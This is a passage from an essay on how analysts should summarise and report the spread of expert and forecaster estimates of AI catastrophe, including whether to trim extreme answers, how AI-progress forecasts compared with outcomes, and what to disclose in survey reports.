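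AI catastrophe is unfamiliar to everybody, so a wide range of answers may correctly reflect that past experience doesn't settle the question. But the networks' disagreement is informative because it can be compared with their disagreement on thousands of other images, and a panel that answers one question provides no such comparison. An analyst could provide one by asking the same people about something better understood, such as a familiar industrial risk, and checking whether their answers vary less.

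#### Which networks to drop

The same paper tests a different filter, based on how well each network fits the training data compared with the best one. Here stricter selection helped, since disagreement from networks that haven't learned the task is mostly noise. The average score on unfamiliar images was 0.93 with the strictest threshold and 0.68 with a loose one, which admitted networks whose fit was only a fifth as good as the best. One of those networks classified only about half of the familiar photographs correctly.

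That supports removing members for incompetence rather than for being unusual. For an expert panel, the equivalent is the test questions of Cooke's model, or a check that the respondent understood the question. However, on the sentence pairs, the range contained the truth 85% of the time with the loose threshold and 25% with the strict one, even though the strict threshold was best for spotting unfamiliar images.

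Wang, Faza and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, also list credal ensembling at its best setting, α = 0. Their figures for it are the same as in the 2025 paper, so they aren't a second test. Their own method changes the source of the disagreement between networks. Networks in an ordinary ensemble differ only because they started from different random values, whereas Wang and colleagues gave each network a different assumption about how far future images would depart from the training images. One network learned only from the hardest half of each batch of examples, another from all of them, and the rest from shares in between. With 20 networks, this method raised the average score to 0.94 and beat the older methods on all five collections.

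If that carries over to people, disagreement between experts with different pictures of how AI will develop improves a combined estimate more than disagreement between experts who merely guess differently, but trimming treats both kinds alike.

Disagreement is more useful for some tasks than others. *probly* (Hofman, Damke and colleagues, 2026) compared many methods on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Ensembles clearly beat a single network at recognizing unfamiliar images, but a single network was highly competitive at deciding which familiar images to leave unanswered because the answer was likely to be wrong. So the case for keeping outliers is strongest when the question is unlike anything the panel has dealt with before.

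#### A 40% cut, with a correction afterwards

In *Optimal Conformal Prediction under Epistemic Uncertainty*, Javanmardi, Waegeman and colleagues (2025) discarded the outlying 40% of their 20 networks, leaving 12. They aimed to turn the remaining predictions into a short list of labels that would contain the right one at least 90% of the time for each item. They dropped 40% to balance this coverage against the length of the list.

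Without correction, the trimmed sets met that target for only 52% of the photographs, 61% of the sentence pairs and 33% of the scans. The researchers then used held-out items, for which they knew how human annotators had split, to work out how much larger the sets needed to be. After this correction, the sets met the target for 90%, 91% and 94% of items, respectively. They also grew. For the scans, the average size rose from 1.4 labels to 1.9, out of a possible two.

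Heavy trimming does little harm when an analyst can check the resulting range against actual outcomes and widen it if it is too narrow. An analyst who trims a panel's estimates of AI catastrophe can't make that correction, because there is no outcome data to check the range against.

### The record of AI forecasts

AI progress is the subject closest to AI catastrophe on which forecasts can already be checked against outcomes. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of these forecasts. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd had joined the Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panel in August 2025, and his own forecasts were mostly bolder than the panel's.

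| Question | Most forecasters | Todd | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by end of 2026 | below Todd's figure | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of programming problems, by end of 2026 | below Todd's figure | 23% | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes with 80% reliability, by end of 2026 | 3 hours | 6 hours | 3 hours by April 2026 |

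On the first two questions, the outcome was far above a forecast that was already higher than most. When the truth lies above every answer in a panel, the highest answer is the most accurate, so trimming even one answer from each end moves the range further from the truth.

The clearest case against discarding extreme answers comes from mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous open questions, was about 2054. OpenAI published a solution to one in September 2026. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving such a problem by the end of 2027. According to Todd, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people who foresaw it. The AI critic Gary Marcus called Schmidt's July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy". A panel that removed answers that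 sounded indefensible would probably have removed Schmidt's.

#### Bold forecasts that were too bold

The highest forecasts were not right about everything. Todd's median forecast for the revenue of leading AI companies at the end of 2026 was $225 billion. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion a year by then, and the two companies passed $100 billion in July. Revenue has therefore exceeded the superforecasters' estimate but may still fall well short of Todd's.

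*AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 in which AI research automates itself within about two years, was one of the most aggressive forecasts of its time. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote the scenario, graded it in February in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* and found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of its pace. A July update raised that to about 75%, and Todd estimates the pace at 70–90%. At 75%, developments that the scenario fitted into 12 months took 16. The scenario was too fast, but anyone who had expected less than half its pace was further off.

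In this record, the truth often lay between the middle of the crowd and its boldest members, and sometimes beyond them, so the main error was one that most of the crowd shared. Trimming both ends of a panel reduces scatter, which was the problem in the economic surveys, but if the panel as a whole is too low, the middle of the narrower range will still be too low.

It is harder to say how much weight this deserves. Todd says a big reason he underestimated progress was that, in early 2025, it was unclear whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last. His forecasts often fell halfway between the old trend and the new one, and the faster trend continued. If other forecasters made the same compromise, their underestimates share one cause, and a dozen of them are closer to one observation than to twelve. Anyone who always expects faster progress would also have looked good over those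 18 months, whatever their reasons. If progress had slowed instead, the lowest forecasts would have been the most accurate.

#### From capabilities to catastrophe

Forecasts of benchmark scores bear only indirectly on the probability of catastrophe. The LEAP medians for catastrophe by 2100 were 2% if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. If those are the only two scenarios, an expert who accepts both figures and gives rapid progress a 20% chance has an overall probability of 3.6%. If they raise that chance to 70% because of the record of underestimates, their overall probability becomes 7.6%. The forecasting record could therefore reasonably double such an estimate. Raising the estimate past 10%, let alone to 99%, would require some further reason to think that rapid progress is more dangerous than the expert had believed.

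Todd also notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now. Capabilities jumped, but the economy mostly stayed the same. Catastrophe depends on further steps, including what AI systems do when people deploy them widely and whether safety measures hold, and the forecasters' record provides no evidence of how well they predict those steps.

The XPT gives some reason to trust the low end of panels forecasting AI catastrophe less than the rest. Its superforecasters gave extinction from AI a much lower probability than its AI experts did, and most of the tournament's zeros came from them, but they have since done worse than the experts on AI progress. This evidence is limited because it compares only two groups, and a group can underestimate how fast a technology will improve and still be right that it won't kill everyone.

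The same caution applies to any method that does well on questions with quick answers. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on traditional forecasting questions, but that researchers still need to learn how this success declines on other kinds, such as conditional questions about how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash. Trimming has an equally narrow record, with successes on inflation, growth and standard data sets. Questions about catastrophe differ from these more than conditional questions differ from ordinary ones.

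### What a trimmed range may claim

Even if trimming makes estimates more accurate, a trimmed range leaves out part of the panel's disagreement, so the heading "range of expert opinion" would be false.

A trimmed range describes most of the experts' answers rather than the probability of catastrophe itself. "Nine of the eleven respondents answered between 0.1% and 30%" is true whatever the right probability turns out to be, and it gives readers information that the raw range does not. Much of the criticism of trimming applies to the stronger claim that the probability of catastrophe lies between 0.1% and 30%. The networks' coverage figures suggest that this kind of claim becomes less reliable with every answer removed, and that it wouldn't be reliable even with the raw range.

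This reply works only if the name stays attached to the figures, and a minister giving a speech is likely to drop it. The shorter version, "Experts say between 0.1% and 30%", presents a count of respondents as a statement about the risk. An analyst who expects this has a reason to choose wording that is hard to shorten, or to avoid trimming extreme answers.

The more accurate figure can also be the wrong one to use. In *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making*, Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues (2026) consider a decision-maker who cares mainly about the worst outcomes. In their example, one result has an 80% chance and the other 20%, and only large forecasting errors count as losses. The best forecast to act on is then about 61% to 39%, because it incurs no loss when the likely result happens and limits the loss when the unlikely one does. They argue that attending to the mean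 while disregarding the tail exposes a decision-maker to the outcomes they want to avoid. A minister with the same priorities could accept that 8.5% is the better estimate for the invented panel and still want to know why one respondent said 99%.

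## Choosing a method and writing the report

Analysts should decide what a range is for before choosing a method. A minister who wants to know why one respondent answered 99% needs the raw range and that person's reasons, while one who worries that a few people misread the question needs a trimmed range. Analysts should check the extreme answers whatever the purpose.

| Purpose of the range | Method | What the analyst must choose | Typical failure |
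|---|---|---|---|
| Show all opinion on the panel | Raw range, printed with the median | Nothing | One person can set each end, and the range widens as more people answer |
| Guard against bad answers | Trimmed range | k, or the share to cut from each end | It drops sincere dissenters, and errors with a common cause can survive the cut |
| Express doubt about a central estimate | Epsilon-contamination around the median | ε | For a rare event, the upper end is little more than ε |
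| Support a decision that depends on a threshold | Test of how many bad answers the conclusion survives | The threshold | Readers mistake a conclusion that survives many bad answers for a true one |

Reporting the raw range requires no choices from the analyst, which is an advantage when the audience suspects that someone has tuned the result. A threshold test requires few choices, because the threshold comes from the decision being made.

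A report with two purposes can give two ranges. Trimming equal numbers of answers from both ends doesn't move the median, so a contamination range around the median stays the same.

### Two real panels

The table applies the methods to the 2026 summit attendees and to the AI authors whom Grace and colleagues surveyed in 2023.

| | Summit attendees, 2026 | AI authors, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Event | Extinction or disempowerment from any cause before 2100 | Extinction or disempowerment from AI, no deadline |
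| Answers | 59 | 1,321 |
| Median | 25% | 5% |
| Raw range | 5% to 95% | 0 to 100% |
| Middle 90% | – | 0 to 70% |
| Middle half | 14% to 50% | about 1% to 20% |
| Contamination range, ε = 10% | 22.5% to 32.5% | 4.5% to 14.5% |

The middle half of the AI authors' answers is an inference, because Grace and colleagues gave its width, 19 points, but not its ends. Since the median is 5%, the lower end must lie between 0 and 5% and the upper end between 19% and 24%. People tend to answer in round numbers, so the ends are most likely 1% and 20%. The answers are public, so an analyst preparing a real report should look up the exact figures.

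Each of these ranges would mislead a reader who saw nothing else. The attendees' raw range suggests that opinion is spread evenly from 5% to 95%, when at least three quarters of them answered 50% or less. It also suggests that experts agree the probability is at least 5%. The AI authors' raw range suggests that the survey found nothing, although at least half of the respondents answered 5% or less. Some answers at the ends of that range may also be mistakes. In the journal version of the study, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) report far more answers of 0% and 100% than they expected to a different question about what drives AI progress, and they suspect that people misunderstood it.

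The midpoint of the AI authors' middle 90% is 35%, seven times their median. Nine of the 59 attendees answered 70% or more, and if the AI authors' middle half does end at 20%, about 330 of them answered 20% or more. A reader who sees only the middle halves might wrongly conclude that anything above them is a fringe view.

The contamination ranges are both exactly ten points wide, but that doesn't show that the two panels agree equally well internally. The middle halves of the attendees' and AI authors' answers overlap between 14% and about 20%, and the two groups answered different questions, so the gap between their contamination ranges doesn't show that they contradict each other. An ε of 10% is equivalent to the weight of about six attendees, or of 132 AI authors.

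#### A gap next to the median

At most 3% of the AI authors gave an answer between 5% and 10%, although half of their contamination range lies there. This is because at least half of them answered 5% or less, and according to Grace and colleagues 47% answered 10% or more.

The median therefore lies at the edge of a gap, and small differences can make it jump. When the question specified human inability to control AI, the share of respondents who answered 10% or more was four points higher, at 51%, and the median was 10% instead of 5%. The same gap may partly explain why the median was 10% among respondents who had graduated in Asia and 5% among those from North America and Europe.

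The median's high breakdown point doesn't protect it here, because far fewer bad answers are needed to move it from 5% to 10% than to push it to 100%. Under Horowitz and Manski's bounds, the median of the sound answers could be 10% if slightly more than 6% of all the answers were unsound. If errors depend on people's opinions, 3% would be enough. "47% put the risk at 10% or more" is a more stable summary of this panel than "the median is 5%".

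A share like this is also easy to test against a threshold. Suppose a minister will act if at least a third of AI researchers put the risk at 10% or more. That condition would still hold if up to 13% of the answers, or about 170, were unsound, whatever those respondents really believed. For the summit, suppose the condition is that the median attendee puts the risk above 10%. At least three quarters of attendees answered 14% or more, so the condition would still hold if nearly a quarter of the panel gave unsound answers. Neither calculation accounts for who was on the panel.

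### Who was on the panel

No method can recover the opinions of people who never answered. Trimming only removes answers, and contamination allows for missing views only to the extent that the analyst gives them weight.

Critics of the summit survey raised this objection as soon as the results came out. One argued that the organisers had chosen attendees partly for their shared views, had given them memos by prominent members of the same circle, and had then presented the poll as the opinion of the field's leaders. This critic guessed that the invited circle accounted for about 30% of thinking about AI safety and existential risk. The organisers accepted that an event on existential risk selects for people who worry about it, but doubted that the memos had much influence, since many attendees probably answered before reading them. They also noted that publishing only the answers that attendees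 agreed to share added a further bias. Another critic suggested judging such a panel by whether it includes the strongest opponents of the consensus from each school of thought.

The critic's 30% is a guess, but it shows how much the selection could matter. The attendees' mean answer was 34%. If they represent 30% of the field and the other 70% could give any answer, the field's mean could be anywhere from 10% to 80%. This is contamination with an ε of 70%, and following up with the attendees would not reduce it.

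The same arithmetic gives a wider range for the AI authors, because only 15% of those contacted took part. Their mean of 16.2% would allow a mean anywhere from about 2% to 87% for everyone contacted. That range assumes we know nothing about the other 85%, but Grace and colleagues had some evidence. Their invitations described the survey vaguely so that its topic wouldn't affect who took part. They also looked for differences between participants and non-participants and found none that would change the results much. Researchers with more than 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to take part as the average person contacted, but seniority made little difference to the answers about extremely bad outcomes.

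Some people refuse to answer because they object to the questions. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to answer the 2023 survey after reading it. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he argued that its framing promotes the idea that AI poses an existential threat. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, has declined to give an exact probability, saying only that AI is less likely than an asteroid to cause extinction. If people who think the risk is negligible are more likely to refuse, even a well-chosen panel will lack some of the lowest answers.

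Surveys of what AI researchers worry about most can be consistent with surveys of the probabilities they give for catastrophe. In Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, extinction was not among the ten concerns that researchers raised most, but someone can put extinction at 5% and still worry more about things that are already happening. The AI authors also expressed broader concern about such problems, and 86% called the spread of false information a substantial or extreme concern.

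Picking panellists by their forecasting record doesn't settle who belongs on the panel either. The XPT's organisers found no significant relation between the experts' accuracy on short-term forecasts and the long-term risks they had predicted. The practical course is to survey several differently chosen groups and report their results separately. Weighting can correct for an overrepresented group, but it can't add a view that nobody on the panel holds.

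### Close agreement among language models

A panel whose members draw on the same sources can produce a narrow range without knowing much. For example, in November 2026 Kauk surveyed 241 language models from 33 developers, asking each the AI authors' question five times at each reasoning setting. Their median was 10%, and the standard deviation was 4.6 points, compared with 23 for the human researchers.

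Surveys, experts, forecasters or the like came up in 18% of the models' explanations, which supports Kauk's view that the answers aren't independent judgements. An analyst who knew nothing about the respondents could trust this panel too much, because it is more than four times the size of the summit's and its middle 90% is only about 12 points wide. Kauk also warns that AI systems may give users the impression of a consensus that doesn't exist among people.

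The models' answers also show why the spread between answers is a poor measure of uncertainty. Each model gave a 90% interval for its own estimate. Newer models' estimates were closer together than those of older models (a standard deviation of 3.4 points against 5.5), but the newer models' intervals had higher upper ends, indicating more doubt.

More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher estimates, from about 7% for the cheapest to 13% for the most expensive. Kauk raises the more favourable possibility that AI systems are beginning to base their answers on some knowledge of their own abilities, but the data don't establish this. One test would be to train models without access to published estimates and see whether they still answer about 10%.

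### How reports handle extreme answers now

People who will never read a survey report now see probabilities of AI catastrophe. In September 2026, Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* described an online panic after millions learned that leading researchers calculate the odds of extinction. The figures in circulation were 10%, 20% and sometimes far higher. People who write the original reports can rarely control how others quote them, but they decide which numbers are easiest to quote.

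The XPT's report plotted individual answers, but the organisers explained in a footnote that they had cut the vertical axis at the 95th percentile of participants plus a small margin. From the plot for extinction from AI by 2030, one reader took the superforecasters' highest answer to be 10%, but an organiser replied that it had been 21.9% in the tournament's first stage. The median was 0.0001%.

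The cut was reasonable, because a linear axis that reaches 22% squashes nearly all the other answers against zero. But an answer missing from a plot can still affect the statistics printed beside it. If 87 superforecasters had answered zero and one had answered 21.9%, the standard deviation would be 2.3 points, close to the 2.6 that the organisers reported. A note on the plot giving the number and size of the answers beyond its edge would have prevented the misreading.

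The Forecasting Research Institute leads its LEAP posts with medians, so a single extreme answer can't distort the headline. The posts describe disagreements in the forecasters' reasoning, but the headline probabilities don't show how far apart the answers were. Some figures could be mistaken for a spread of opinion. The median expert gave a 25% chance that a major government would restrict an AI release by 2028, 50% by 2030 and 75% by 2034. Those three numbers show how the median forecast rises over time, and experts could differ widely around each.

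The forecasting group Samotsvety estimated the probability that AI would cause more than a million deaths in a single year within ten years. The summary table gives an aggregate of 10% with a full range of 1% to 40%, and the text below it lists all six answers (1%, 2%, 10%, 16%, 35% and 40%), so readers can test the result. Trimming one answer from each end gives a range of 2% to 35%, so neither end depends much on one person. The aggregate, a geometric mean of odds, is more sensitive. It falls to 7% without the highest answer and rises to almost 15% without the lowest.

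Listing the answers also reveals weaknesses in other rows. For a third world war, the answers are 10%, 10%, 12% and 40%, so one forecaster accounts for nearly the whole width of the range. For biological weapons, the range is a narrow 2% to 2.5%, but only three people answered. According to a footnote, some ranges in the table run from the lowest to the highest answer, while others are 90% confidence intervals from a model, so the column mixes two different quantities. The lowest and highest answers also leave out each forecaster's own uncertainty. One forecaster commented that they wavered between 0.2% and 20% on AI, a spread that covers much of the panel's range.

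Reports also commonly count how many risks exceed a threshold. *Prioritizing risks from AI*, a 2026 study of 272 experts, reports as its headline that 18 of 24 types of risk have a more than 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. It defines a catastrophe as more than a million deaths, losses above $100 billion or intangible harm on a civilizational scale. The count is easy to remember, but it doesn't show whether a risk passed the threshold narrowly or how many answers would have to change for it not to pass.

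Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, recommends showing the middle half of the answers and suggests wording to explain that a quarter of the experts gave a figure below that range and a quarter gave one above it. He was much more confident that showing the spread was an improvement than that his choice of the median was. He also found that news coverage had favoured one of the survey's two headline dates for automation, and argued that offering no single headline result leaves room for selective quotation.

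A summary of the summit survey along these lines might read: "In a February 2026 survey, 59 people who were due to attend a summit on existential risk gave a median probability of 25% that humanity will go extinct or permanently lose power before 2100, from any cause. About a quarter answered 14% or less and about a quarter 50% or more. The lowest answer was 5% and the highest 95%." This is longer than "experts say 25%", but anyone who shortens it has to choose what to leave out.

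### What to disclose

AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the AI-author surveys says that misunderstandings of the method spread, perhaps partly because the organisation had described it too briefly. The list below is short enough to fit in a box beside the main figure. Its entries describe the invented panel, assuming the analyst invited 15 people and got 11 answers.

| Item | Entry for the invented panel |
|---|---|
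| Question wording | The full text, including the definition of catastrophe, the deadline and the answer format |
| Number of answers | 11 from 15 invitations, with a sentence on how the analyst chose whom to invite |
| Raw extremes | 0.0001% and 99%; both respondents confirmed their figures |
| Number of zeros | None |
| Rule and parameter | Cut two answers from each end (k = 2), which gives 0.5% to 20% around a median of 5% |
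| When the analyst fixed the rule | Before the survey opened |
| Results under neighbouring parameters | 0.1% to 30% for k = 1; 1% to 10% for k = 3 |

The question's wording matters even to readers who trust the analyst. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* needed a correction because it misreported a question that asked respondents to predict other people's judgements. A critic could find the mistake by comparing the report with the question.

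The rule should cover trimming and any other editing of the data. Grace and colleagues, for example, changed an answer of "<20" to 20 and removed sets of answers that gave a lower probability for a later deadline. They described these edits in their paper and had registered their analysis plan in advance. Registering a plan is the best evidence that an analyst fixed a rule before seeing the answers.

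Showing results under nearby parameter values matters most when the choice of value is arbitrary. Adamczewski considered winsorizing, which replaces answers beyond a limit with the limit, for example by changing every answer below 10% to 10%. He judged the choice of limit so subjective, and its effect so large, that he used the technique only for exploration and not for headline results. He also published his code so that others could rerun the analysis with different settings.

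Publishing every answer would let readers work out most of the table themselves, but it could compromise respondents' privacy, especially on a small panel, where colleagues may easily guess who answered 99%. The analyst can ask respondents for permission, as the summit's organisers did, and state how many refused. If the person with the most extreme answer refuses, the analyst should make clear that the published answers don't cover the panel's full range, without giving the missing figure.
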